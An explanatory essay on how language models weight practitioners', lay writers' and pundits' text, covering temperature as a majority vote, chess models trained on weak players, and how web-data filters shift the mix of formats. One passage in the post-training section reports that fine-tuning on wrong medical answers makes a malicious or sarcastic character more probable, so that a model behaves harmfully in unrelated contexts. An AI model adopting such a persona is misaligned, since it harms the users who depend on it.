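# Whose Expertise Language Models Imitate in Medicine, Law and Strategy

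## How imitation divides its weight among the people who wrote the text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict text that people wrote. In medicine, law and strategy, only a small part of that text comes from practitioners, meaning people who make the field's decisions for a living, such as treating physicians, sitting judges and serving officials. The rest comes from students, people with no training in the field (whose forum posts and comments are called lay text here), and pundits, who earn a living by commenting on decisions that others make. A model that imitates all of this writing might judge like the practitioners, like one of the larger groups, or like nobody in particular.

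Antibiotics do not work against viruses, and 98% of the healthcare workers in a European survey knew this, according to the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) in *First-of-its kind survey reveals gaps in European healthcare workers' knowledge and attitudes*. Far fewer members of the public know it. In the EU's Eurobarometer polls, 36% of Europeans answered correctly in 2009 and 43% in 2016, ECDC reported, and 50% did in 2022, according to EUbusiness. In France, two in five adults in 2024 did not know that antibiotics do nothing against flu, as Opatowski, Fegueux and Randriamampianina (2025) found in *Antibiotic Resistance*. If a language model is trained on what all these people write and then asked whether antibiotics work against viruses, whose answer will it predict?

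### What prediction rewards

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of documents and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call the result a base model. It predicts documents, and developers have not yet turned it into an assistant.

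Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Confident wrong predictions raise the loss much more than hedged ones. Suppose the same question occurs many times in the training text, followed by answer A 64% of the time and answer B 36% of the time. A model that gives B a probability of 0.36 has an average loss of 0.65 (in natural logarithms). A model that gives B 0.9, because practitioners favour it and know best, has a loss of 1.51. Training pushes the second model toward the first because the loss depends on which answer followed, not on which answer is correct.

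Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) state the general result in *Transcendence* that the model with the lowest cross-entropy reproduces the plain average of its writers' answer distributions. They assume unlimited data, a model that can take any form, and that every writer is equally likely to have supplied each answer. They leave unequal weights to later work. Unequal weights matter here because practitioners are a small minority of writers, and extending the result to cover them requires only the ordinary rules of probability.

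Imagine collecting every place in the training text where a given prompt occurs, and sorting the continuations by the group that wrote them. The share of continuations that come from group *g* and also give a certain answer is the share that come from *g*, times the share of *g*'s continuations that give that answer. Adding up over the groups yields the perfect imitator's prediction:

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{g}P(g\mid\text{prompt})\;p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt},g)$$

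This weighted average is the mixture. The first factor is the group's weight, and Bayes' rule takes it apart:

$$P(g\mid\text{prompt})=\frac{P(g)\,p(\text{prompt}\mid g)}{\sum_h P(h)\,p(\text{prompt}\mid h)}$$

So a group's weight depends on how much of the text it writes, P(*g*), and on how typical the prompt is of the contexts in which it writes. A group that writes a tenth of the text can have nearly all the weight on a prompt that hardly anyone else would produce. *PICLe* (2024), which presents a method for getting a model to adopt a chosen personality, uses the same decomposition with "personas" in place of groups. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) treats the unobserved "concept" behind a prompt in much the same way.

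The group in the formula is the one that writes the continuation, and somebody else may have written the prompt. For example, on a site where patients ask and doctors reply, a question in lay language is good evidence that a doctor's answer comes next.

### A worked example

Suppose lay writers produce 90% of the text on some question and give answer B 30% of the time, while practitioners produce the other 10% and give B 90% of the time. If the prompt doesn't indicate who is writing, a model that imitates this text will answer B with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36.

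Now suppose the prompt is written in a practitioner's register (the vocabulary and style that show what kind of writer produced a text), and that a practitioner is 20 times more likely than a lay writer to use it. The odds on a practitioner rise from 1:9 to 20:9, which gives practitioners a weight of about 69%, and B rises to about 71%. Neither group has changed its views or how much it writes.

The answer a user sees also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours its most probable answer. In the usual form, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as *T* approaches zero, the probability of the most probable answer approaches one.

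| How many times likelier the prompt is from a practitioner | Practitioners' weight | B at temperature 1 | B at temperature 0.5 | B near temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no cue) | 10% | 36% | 24% | never |
| 4.5 | 33% | 50% | 50% | tie |
| 20 | 69% | 71% | 86% | always |
| 100 | 92% | 85% | 97% | always |

Near zero, a gradual shift in weight turns into a jump. Below a ratio of 4.5 the model never gives the practitioners' answer, and above it the model always does. (Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature acts as a majority vote among the writers.)

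The antibiotics question is close to such a tipping point. With the same invented 90:10 split and healthcare workers still at 98%, the correct answer gets 48.5% when the public is at its 2016 level, and a model near temperature zero is always wrong. When the public is at its 2022 level, the correct answer gets 55% and the model is always right, although the practitioners' knowledge hasn't changed. Survey answers are only a stand-in for text, and people who post about antibiotics may be better or worse informed than people who answer surveys.

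### Register as evidence of the writer

The factor of 20 is made up, so it matters whether trained models infer who is writing. Andreas (2022) tested this in *Language Models as Agent Models*, using an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe a set of propositions A, B-type authors believe a different set B, and the third type believes all of them, contradictions included. Andreas generated 10,000 articles without author labels, each containing ten propositions from a single author, and trained a small network to predict them. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. The network also generated each article as if one author had written it. Of these articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type, and the remaining 36% fitted only the author who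 believes everything. When Andreas set the internal state to its average over A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

The 36% for answer B in the worked example therefore applies across many draws. Within one document, a good predictor settles on a kind of author and keeps writing like that author. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) applies this idea to truth, hypothesizing that truthful writers resemble each other enough for a model to infer from the context that one of them is writing.

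Real prose reveals a lot about its author. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) lists clues that appear in explanations of who wrote a text, including punctuation habits, tone, grammatical slips and signs of the author's native language. Models can misread such clues. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to match three short texts to three people, and most were confidently wrong about the one text in which a young author wrote formally. This is a tiny case study with a deliberately difficult item, but in the formula such a mistake puts the weight on the wrong group.

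In medicine, researchers can test this more directly by keeping the facts of a case fixed and changing the voice. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 exam cases in a clinical voice and in two patients' voices, then gave the retellings to 12 fairly small open models. The models' accuracy was 9.6 points lower on the cases told in the patients' voices. The gap halved when the models first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical vignette.

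The evidence that a patient's voice calls up lay text is thin, although that would explain this pattern. The patients' versions were more than twice as long and were generated with different settings, and Singh and colleagues do not claim that register alone is the cause. Some of the errors also don't look like lay beliefs. When a patient with frontotemporal dementia says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", 8 of 11 models choose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for its hallucinations. This error comes from misreading a denial, not from an opinion that any group of writers holds.

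The effect nearly disappears in the strongest models. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, rewrote 400 real hospital cases in six registers, from anxious to highly educated, and found that the diagnostic accuracy of five frontier models varied by less than 3 points. Most of those scores were above 90%, which left little room for improvement between registers. Every prompt also named the hospital department and asked for a ranked differential diagnosis, so it contained a practitioner cue however the patient talked. The study did not test conversations, where a patient's manner can change what the model asks next.

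### What post-training changes

All these medical results come from models that had gone through the second stage, post-training. In this stage, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust it to make helpful, accurate responses more likely and inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues think of the base model as an author who can write many characters. In their view, post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

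Post-training shifts much of the weight in the formula before the user types anything. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why a model trained on wrong answers to medical questions starts to behave harmfully in unrelated contexts. They argue that wrong answers are more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character, so training on them makes that character more probable. Post-training can also change the answers the chosen character gives, because it rewards the responses developers prefer, however rare or common those are in anyone's writing. The mixture that follows from a base model's training objective is therefore only a starting point for a chatbot, and later training may have obscured it.

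### Popular misconceptions, then and now

Language models in 2021 clearly repeated common human errors. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested them on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that Californians may not marry a first cousin. With the best prompt, it was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Imitation should produce this pattern, since a better predictor of human text reproduces popular mistakes more faithfully.

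Lin and colleagues had discarded many questions that GPT-3 got right, so 58% does not estimate its accuracy on ordinary questions. They also checked that odd wording did not cause the low scores. When they changed one to three words in each question to make it plain trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores.

That pattern has since disappeared. *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reported that scores now seemed to rise with model size even for base models, and that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to the human level. Chat models did much better than base models of similar general ability, which points to post-training as the cause. Why the base models improved is less clear. One possible explanation, consistent with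 the formula, is that better predictors are also better at recognising the writer, and questions that sound like a trick quiz tend to appear where somebody is about to correct a myth.

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) sorted the benchmark's true answers from its false ones with 68.9% accuracy without looking at the questions, using six surface features such as length, hedging and the number of negations. A high score today is therefore weak evidence about whose beliefs a model has absorbed.

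### Three reasons for missing a practitioner's judgment

In the worked example, the reason is that other writers outnumber the practitioners. The model contains the practitioners' answer, at 90%, and only the weight is wrong. A better cue in the prompt or more practitioner text in training should bring the answer out.

Another problem is that the formula uses what practitioners write, and a profession's official account of how it decides may differ from how it actually decides. Suppose practitioners write B 90% of the time but choose B in only 40% of their cases. The cue that raises the model's rate of B from 36% to 71% then moves it further from what practitioners do. More of the same text will not help, because it does not record the missing judgments.

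The written consensus may also be wrong, including the part practitioners wrote. Whether training corrects an error seems to depend on whether the error is shared. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters put 59% of its probability on the correct solution, where copying frequencies would give 50%. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, so training did not favor it. There were exceptions, as smaller models showed no preference even against random errors, and the correct solution was somewhat favored over one other single-rule error. Still, a mistake shared by a whole profession looks much more like the consistent false rule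 than like random errors.

A benchmark of correct answers isn't enough to separate the three explanations. One also needs to vary the practitioner cue and compare the model with both what practitioners published and records of what they decided. If a stronger cue closes the gap to the recorded decisions, the practitioners were merely outnumbered in the text. If it brings the model closer to the textbooks but no closer to the case files, the practitioners' judgment went unwritten. A wrong consensus shows up only in outcomes, when the model agrees with both the textbooks and the case files but the patient still gets worse. Several of these explanations can hold at once, and a model may also just be bad at a task. For example, GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is not a popular misconception.

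Agreement with practitioners does not show that a model learned from them. In the unwritten case above, the model with no cue gave B 36% of the time, close to the practitioners' 40%, but lay writers supplied three quarters of that 36%. Low temperature can produce the same misleading agreement on a larger scale. If lay writers favour B by 55 to 45, a model trained only on their text will always give B near temperature zero, and will agree with practitioners more consistently than the lay writers do. Better evidence comes from mistakes that practitioners make and lay people do not, or from training a second model without the practitioners' text and seeing what changes. Zhang and colleagues ran the second kind of experiment in chess, where they could keep every strong player's games out of the training data.

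## Chess: a model trained only on weak players

Chess players have ratings that rise when they win and fall when they lose, so researchers can exclude players above a certain level from the training data and then measure how well the resulting model plays. Zhang and colleagues did this with three language models, trained on games from January to October 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website. Each model had 50 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). One learned from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and the third from players up to 1500. Even the highest of these limits is below the average Lichess rating of 1525 that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) reported in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They found that only 5% of players were rated below 1000.

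The training text consisted of game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with the result but no ratings. Zhang and colleagues never gave the models the rules or a view of the board. To rate the models, they had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a program built to find the strongest chess move, at three reduced levels of strength. The weakest level was rated about 1550 on Lichess. A model that failed to write a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

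### From the bottom 5% to the average

At a temperature near zero (0.001), the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500. Zhang and colleagues elsewhere put the 1000 model at about 1450, which is still 450 points above anyone it learned from. These two models surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, and the 1500 model did not surpass its players at all.

A rating of 1500 is roughly the Lichess average, so imitating the weakest players produced an average player, far below master level. Language models trained by other methods can now play much better. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), one model's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds of search distillation, which trains a model on the results of searching through possible moves.

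To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000 model played at temperature 0.001 and compared each move with 100 moves drawn from the same model at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Stockfish's estimate of the average chance of winning rose only from 37.8% to 40.0%.

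Although the average gain was small, lowering the temperature added more than 5 points in some positions and hardly mattered in most. In one example, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and all but one of Black's moves lose heavily. As the temperature falls, the model's probability converges on that one move. Weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, so a model that avoids a few of these mistakes can gain hundreds of rating points while most of its moves stay mediocre.

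### When the most common move is the best one

Zhang and colleagues prove that plain imitation cannot produce this improvement. Suppose *k* players contribute equally, and player *i* earns an average reward *R*ᵢ (in chess, the chance of winning after the move). At temperature 1, a perfect imitator plays each player's moves in equal proportion, so its reward is their average:

$$R_{\text{imitator}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i\;\le\;\max_i R_i$$

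A model that samples moves from its players performs at their average, which cannot exceed the best player's performance. At low temperature, the model can exceed this limit because it plays the most common move instead. A second proposition states that a model at a low enough temperature beats the best player exactly when always playing the most common move would. In this majority vote, the winning move needs more votes than any other move, but not necessarily more than half.

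The vote can outperform the individual players in two ways. If a single player knows the best move but sometimes picks at random, low temperature removes the slips. If there are several players, each perfect in one kind of position and random in the rest, the one who knows the answer decides the vote. With ten such players and 20 legal moves, the nine who are guessing give each move 4.5% of the total, and the tenth adds 10% to the best move, which wins with 14.5%. This works as long as the players who are guessing don't favor the same wrong move.

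Two invented positions show how much depends on that condition. In both, players find the best move 40% of the time. In the first, the other 60% of moves are split evenly among six errors, while in the second they are all the same tempting capture.

| Temperature | Best move played, errors scattered | Best move played, error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
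| Near zero | always | never |

The players are equally good in both positions, but the vote makes the model choose the best move almost always in one and almost never in the other. When 40% of players find the best move, the vote fails if more than 40% make the same mistake, which is two thirds of those who go wrong. If fewer than 60% of the positions in a game are traps of this kind, the model near temperature zero still outplays the players it learned from. It can have a higher rating than every player in its data and still repeat their most common mistakes.

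The most important assumption behind these proofs is that all contributors have equal weight in every position. In medicine, this would mean that a cardiologist and a passer-by are equally likely to answer a question about heart rhythm. The proofs also assume unlimited data, but most chess positions after about move 15 occur only once, so the data contain only one player's move for each. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model fills this gap by treating similar positions alike, and they show that its internal states distinguish won positions from openings. This makes generalisation plausible, but it doesn't show that the players' errors cancel out across similar positions.

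### Whether players' errors scatter

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model failed to surpass its sources because its players were too alike. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. In about 3,000 common positions from each dataset, they found that players' choices varied less as the rating cap rose. *UniMaia* (2026), which presents a later model of human play, likewise describes lower-rated games as more random and harder to predict. However, Zhang and colleagues' measure omits most of the middlegame, and a wide spread of moves does not show that the most popular one is good.

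Another family of models casts doubt on this explanation. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human moves from the board. Each was trained on 12 million games from a single rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900, and plays the move it rates most probable. In Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, the developers report that every version plays above the level of its training games. They compare the 1100 version to a committee of 1100-rated players whose mistakes average out. That version's Lichess rating was 1510 in one rapid game, and its page has shown 1446 in blitz, a faster format.

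So the committee effect also appears in a different kind of network, and at ratings where Zhang and colleagues did not find it. The 1500 model may have been too weak to benefit. A small model can play far worse than the experts it imitates. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a text-only model of the same size on the games of ten grandmasters, whose ratings averaged 2817. The copies scored only 58% to 66% against Stockfish's lowest level, counting draws as half, and lost 13% to 22% of their games through illegal moves.

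Even in chess, players share some errors. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg define a blunder as a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Maia predicts human blunders better than Leela does, an engine that learned by playing against itself. If blunders were purely random, training on human games would give no such advantage. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 also choose the same move in 65% of positions, though many of those moves are obvious.

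Crowds have played chess by voting on moves, with mixed results. TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that a crowd of Chess.com users drew with the world number one in 2025. Earlier crowds lost to Garry Kasparov in 1999 and Viswanathan Anand in 2024, according to Xataka On's *Magnus Carlsen Is the Greatest Chess Player in History*. The 2025 draw is weak evidence about independent errors, because the voters could debate each move first (Popular Science, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*) and had advisers (The Week in Chess, *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*).

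### Skill as a hidden variable

The assumption of equal contributors also leaves out what a model can infer about the players. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a text-only model on 16 million Lichess games with no rating cap. He then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input, to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe trained on the same network with random weights. The model was never given ratings, but estimating a player's skill helps to predict the next move.

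Karvonen also changed the model's estimate of player skill. He averaged the model's internal state over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players, and called the difference a skill vector. Subtracting this vector during play cut the model's score against the lowest level of Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it in normal games raised the score only to 72.3%.

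Adding the skill vector helped much more when the game began with 20 random moves. These openings reduced the model's score to 16.7%, and the vector raised it to 43.2%, recovering about half of the loss. The probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. The likely explanation is that a random opening looks like the work of bad players, so the model predicts more bad moves even though it could play better ones. The rest of the loss may be due to the unfamiliar positions.

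In the mixture formula, the opening moves shift weight between groups of players, just as register does in prose. Inferring skill this way can only move the 1000 model toward the best players in its data, who were rated 1000. Something like the vote must explain how it reached 1500.

Later versions of Maia take the player's rating as an input. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one, and *Chessformer* (2026) represents each rating as a blend of two learned vectors, one for very weak play and one for engine-level play. Changing the rating changes which players the model imitates, without retraining.

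In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a model's knowledge when it imitates a beginner. They selected over a million positions in which the chess model Maia-2 blunders at its lowest skill setting but finds the best move at higher ones. At every setting, probes could detect 172 chess concepts in the model's internal state, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96% accuracy. Retraining only the output layer, which turns the internal state into a move, raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. Retraining that layer only on internal states from the highest setting still raised it to 80.0%.

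The model therefore had the information needed for the better move even when it blundered. The result is limited because each retrained layer specialised in one concept and usually made play worse on others. Maia-2 had also learned from strong players, so the experiment shows a model failing to use knowledge that was in its data, rather than building knowledge from weak play. If language models work similarly, a lay answer to a medical question would not prove that the model lacks the practitioners' answer.

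### Denoising, selection and generalization

Majority voting is only one way a model can outperform its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls it denoising and distinguishes it from two other ways, selection and generalization. The paper tests all three with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places, so that no model could know the facts beforehand.

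In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly near temperature zero, but its accuracy stayed close to 20% at temperature 1. As in the first invented chess position, the truth was more common than any particular error.

Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a vote can fail. Selection can still succeed if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose two specialists are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. On a test divided equally between the fields, each specialist scores 60%. A model that simply imitates their combined text scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%, even at temperature 1. The proof that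 imitation cannot beat the best contributor no longer applies, because the weights on the two specialists differ between questions.

For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues show that selection requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0$$

where *r* is an expert's average reward on question *x* and *g* is the expert's share of the text about it. On average, whoever knows more about a question must also write more about it. This is necessary but not sufficient. If physicians answered every medical question better than lay writers, a plain imitator of both could never beat the physicians, because any lay answer in the mixture would lower its score.

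In the selection experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model still came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they kept to their own subjects. Frisoni and colleagues found something similar in chess. They joined five of their grandmaster models with a router, a component that chooses which two to use at each step. The combined model scored 15 points higher than the original model against the lowest level of Stockfish, and it also beat a version whose components had learned from random portions of the same games. It beat an average of the five models' weights by at most 3 points, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing the right models.

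Generalization means combining facts from several experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. It was the hardest of the three. On questions that required one fact from each of two experts, the model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a baseline that used simple shortcuts. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its accuracy to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that this step turns the problem back into selection, since one expert knows the first half of the answer and another knows the second.

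### What chess lacks

Zhang and colleagues also tested low temperature outside chess, on reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles. It improved the scores of several language models, but the researchers did not compare the models with the people whose writing the models had learned from. Whether low temperature lets a model outperform its sources depends on conditions that chess mostly meets and professional fields often do not.

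Chess players usually have dozens of legal moves, so they can make many different mistakes. Many professional questions have only two possible answers, such as whether to operate or whether to uphold a ruling. Everyone who gets such a question wrong gives the same wrong answer, so voting helps only if most people are already right. On the antibiotics question, for example, adding more lay writers won't cancel out a popular false belief.

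Chess players also find out about their mistakes quickly. A player who takes a poisoned pawn loses the game and may remember why. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a cold sees the patient recover, as would have happened anyway, and may keep prescribing them. People who write about medicine, law or strategy also learn from one another's texts, so a thousand articles may repeat one person's opinion.

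Every proof above assumes a reward that gives each answer an agreed score. In chess, Stockfish provides that score. In law, two judges can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about the right sentence, and there is no equivalent of Stockfish to settle which of them is wrong. In strategy, a decision happens once, and nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. A majority vote in such a field gives the most common view, but calling it better than the individual views requires a standard that the field may not have.

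Lichess records the moves players made under pressure, not their later explanations of how they choose moves. Any gap between what players do and what they write about it therefore could not affect Zhang and colleagues' models, whereas a model trained on medical or legal text learns largely from what practitioners write about their work.

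## Web text: how much is amateur writing, and what filtering it does

The shares in the worked example, 90% lay text and 10% practitioner text, were invented. The closest real figures are for types of page, not types of author. They come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in openly documented training sets.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens from this archive into 24 topics and 24 formats, after removing duplicates and obvious noise. They used a large language model to label a sample of pages, then trained a much smaller model to reproduce those labels. When the large model labelled with high confidence, the two models' topic labels matched 93.5% of the time and their format labels 91.8%.

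Personal blogs are the biggest format, at 22.9% of the text. Comment sections and discussion forums make up 8.3% and question-and-answer sites 0.8%, so almost a third of the text is in formats where anyone can publish. Academic writing makes up 2.7%, about a twelfth as much. Editorials, essays and other long pieces by professional writers, the closest category to pundit text, make up 6.6%, and news articles 9.0%. Much of the rest, such as product pages (11.5%) and pages that only list other content (7.9%), contains little judgment.

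By topic, politics makes up 7.9% of the text, finance and business 7.5%, health 6.5%, and crime and law 3.1%. Wettig and colleagues tabulate topics and formats separately, so the share of blogs within health has to be estimated. They found topic and format close to independent, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.10 (0 means independent, 1 means each label determines the other). If the two were fully independent, health text would match the whole corpus, with 32% blogs, comments and forums and 2.7% academic writing, and academic writing about health would be 0.18% of the corpus. The real share is probably higher, because medicine is a large part of academic publishing and particular topics and formats can be strongly linked even when the overall mutual information is low.

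### What the labels leave out

A page's format is weak evidence of what its author knows. A cardiologist's blog and a patient's blog get the same label. Amateurs write many of the "knowledge articles", a format that includes Wikipedia. The academic writing label covers student theses, as well as papers on sentencing or deterrence by scholars who have never sentenced anyone or served in a government. A health ministry's press release announcing a policy counts as organisational news, although it is an official account written inside the institution that sets the policy.

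The topics don't match the professions either. Health includes wellness and veterinary science, financial litigation falls under business, and the legislative process falls under politics.

Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, labelled a much larger corpus of 24 trillion tokens. Some of their twelve labels sound closer to expertise, including education level and technical correctness. Education level describes the background a reader needs, not the author's training, and technical correctness proved hard to label consistently. They measured how well three open models agreed with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On a random sample of pages, the open models scored between 0.80 and 0.89 for detailed page type but only between 0.52 and 0.60 for technical correctness. The small model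 that finally labelled the corpus reached 0.72.

The reference labels came from language models rather than doctors or lawyers, so even a perfect match with them would show only that models agree on what is correct. The premise that amateurs write more of this text than practitioners is therefore plausible but unmeasured. Amateur formats clearly outweigh academic ones, but the labels don't show the practitioners' share, and physicians' hospital records mostly stay off the open web.

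### How a filter chooses pages

Developers rarely train on raw web text. Hojel and colleagues cut 248.4 billion pages to 23.6 billion by removing duplicates, non-English pages and pages that failed simple tests, such as a 50-word minimum. Many developers then apply a quality filter, a program that scores documents and keeps only the high-scoring ones.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to filter web text. A developer picks a small reference set of good documents. A program turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. A simple classifier learns to separate reference documents from ordinary web pages, then gives every web page a score between 0 and 1. The developer trains the language model on the highest-scoring pages, such as the top 10%.

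An ideal classifier gives document *x* the score

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two probabilities say how common such a document is in the reference set and on the web. The ranking depends on their ratio. A page therefore scores well if it resembles the reference set and also if it is unlike the rest of the web.

Suppose a developer uses physicians' writing as the reference set, and 60% of it is plain advice to patients and 40% is technical case discussion. On the web as a whole, 20% of pages resemble the advice and 5% resemble the case discussion. Advice is then 3 times as common in the reference set as on the web, and case discussion is 8 times as common. A filter that ranks pages by this ratio and keeps the top 5% of the web would keep only case discussion, even though most of the physicians' writing is advice.

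Nait Saada and colleagues found this effect when they trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of a web corpus, using five reference sets. Stricter filtering generally raised the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But the models usually got better at predicting the reference text at first and then got worse. With two of the reference sets, models trained on strictly filtered pages predicted the reference text less well than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

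To explain this, they split one reference set into ten parts by score. Stricter filters steadily improved predictions on the top tenth and sharply worsened them on the bottom tenth. If the same holds for professional writing, a filter built from practitioners' documents will select pages that resemble some of those documents, mainly those least like ordinary web text.

### Scores for expertise

Another kind of filter relies on a language model's opinion of each page. The developers of FineWeb-Edu, a widely used training set, asked a model to rate the educational value of web pages and trained a small classifier to copy the ratings. QuRating, a method from 2024, uses comparisons instead. As Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) explain in *Edu-QuRating*, a judge model sees two texts and chooses the one that better meets some criterion. A smaller model then learns to give each text a score *s*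 such that

$$P(\text{judge prefers } j \text{ to } i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_j-s_i)}}$$

Two texts with equal scores each win half of their comparisons, and a text that scores 2 points higher wins 88%. The scorer rates one text at a time, so scoring a whole corpus takes relatively little compute. Garrod and colleagues trained such scorers for educational criteria, including factual accuracy, on comparisons made by GPT-4.1-mini. Their best scorer predicted 91.7% of GPT-4.1-mini's choices on pairs left out of training, and they applied the scorers to 322 million documents.

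Two of these methods come close to scoring expertise. According to Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, QuRating's criteria include writing style and expertise, and a later method called Meta-rater scores professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. Neither method's results strongly support selecting pages for these qualities. QuRating's models predicted text best when trained on pages chosen for writing style, but on other tasks they did hardly better than models trained on pages chosen at random. Meta-rater learns how much weight to give each score, and educational value received the most.

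QuRating's expertise score also measures how much expertise a text requires of its reader, so a crank's treatise on quantum healing may score higher than a surgeon's plain answer to a worried patient. All these scores also reflect a language model's standards for good writing. If that model favors text that sounds professional, whether or not it shows professional judgment, the filter repeats the error across hundreds of millions of pages.

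### Which pages survive

Wettig and colleagues measured how two popular filters, the FineWeb-Edu classifier and one from DCLM, change the make-up of their corpus. DCLM is a project that compares ways of selecting training text. The DCLM filter's reference set consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4, together with answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where volunteers explain things in simple terms.

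| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer sites | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Editorials, essays and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

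FineWeb-Edu raises the share of encyclopedias and research papers, and cuts the ratio of blogs, comments and forums to academic writing from about 12:1 to 2:1. DCLM also raises the academic share, but it increases those amateur formats from 32% of the text to 41%, which is unsurprising because the filter was trained partly on Reddit data. Both filters also favor editorials and essays, so in politics and strategy they may well increase the share of writing by pundits.

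Filtering also affects fields differently. FineWeb-Edu raises the share of health text from 6.5% to 14.3%, but cuts finance and business from 7.5% to 3.7% and crime and law from 3.1% to 2.2%. Both filters are meant to select for quality, but they favor different fields and formats.

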